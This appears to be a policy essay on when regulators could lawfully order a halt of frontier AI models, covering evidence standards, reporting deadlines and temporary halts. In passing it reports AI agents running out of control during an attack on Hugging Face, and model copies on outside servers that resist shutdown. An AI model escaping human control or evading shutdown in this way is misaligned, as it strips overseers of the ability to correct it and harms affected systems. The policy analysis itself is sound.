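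For biological weapons, a capability evaluation can show that a model gives expert answers, and a trial can show whether novices benefit from them. Neither can show that someone is about to use the model in an attack. A judge would probably not call an epidemic imminent if its annual chance was 0.6%, the figure in GovAI's hypothetical example. The department might meet the standard with intelligence about a particular plot, but arresting the plotters would then be a more direct remedy than suspending the model for everyone.

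The standard is easier to meet for cyberattacks and loss of control once something has gone wrong. If thieves stole the weights of a model that could break into hardened systems, or agents were moving through a power company's network, officials would have evidence from logs and victims as well as test scores. The Hugging Face attack would have been a harder case. Officials could have shown that the agents were out of control, but to predict $1 billion in damage they would have needed to know what the agents would do next.

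They would also have needed to hear about the attack within the roughly two and a half days it lasted. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent risk, and the Commerce Department must then go to court. California's deadline is 48 hours, but it would presumably start when the company discovered the incident. For fast attacks, the developer's own monitoring and a working shutdown procedure will matter more than either government's power to order a halt.

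California's officials could meet their standard more often, because they could act on a serious risk of losing human control without predicting the cost. But "compelling evidence" is still a demanding standard. If legislators wrote "credible evidence" instead, a single alarming test might be enough, and officials could make the kind of mistake that Anthropic accuses the Commerce Department of making in June. UA.News reports some protections against such mistakes. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and end the order once the danger had passed, and the Office of Emergency Services would investigate after every shutdown.

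No method could show when automated AI research becomes too risky, so a cap on it would rest on officials' judgement. Officials could at least measure how much computing power a company uses for it, if the law defines AI research tightly enough that companies can't relabel the work. An order to shut down a model would do little about copies already running elsewhere. According to Al Bayan, the California report acknowledges that models on independent outside servers are difficult to disable.

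Officials could more easily prove the procedural failures described in Anthropic's June framework, such as skipping a required test or giving an evaluator too little access, because a court can establish them from records and witnesses. A law could block a release until the developer had done the required work, and reserve emergency halts for models that pose an immediate threat. Developers could not then avoid restrictions by failing to look for evidence of danger, and officials could require a test without predicting a catastrophe.

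An expiry date would make an emergency halt easier to justify on incomplete evidence. Anthropic's framework includes an optional temporary halt that ends after a set period unless a court upholds it. OpenAI and its outside testers learned a lot about Astra in less than a month, so a 30-day limit would give officials time to run tests and force them to return with results. An expiry date is riskier for a whole law, because the legislature might let a useful protection lapse through deadlock or lobbying. A compulsory yearly review is safer for permanent rules, particularly if officials can then change a threshold themselves.
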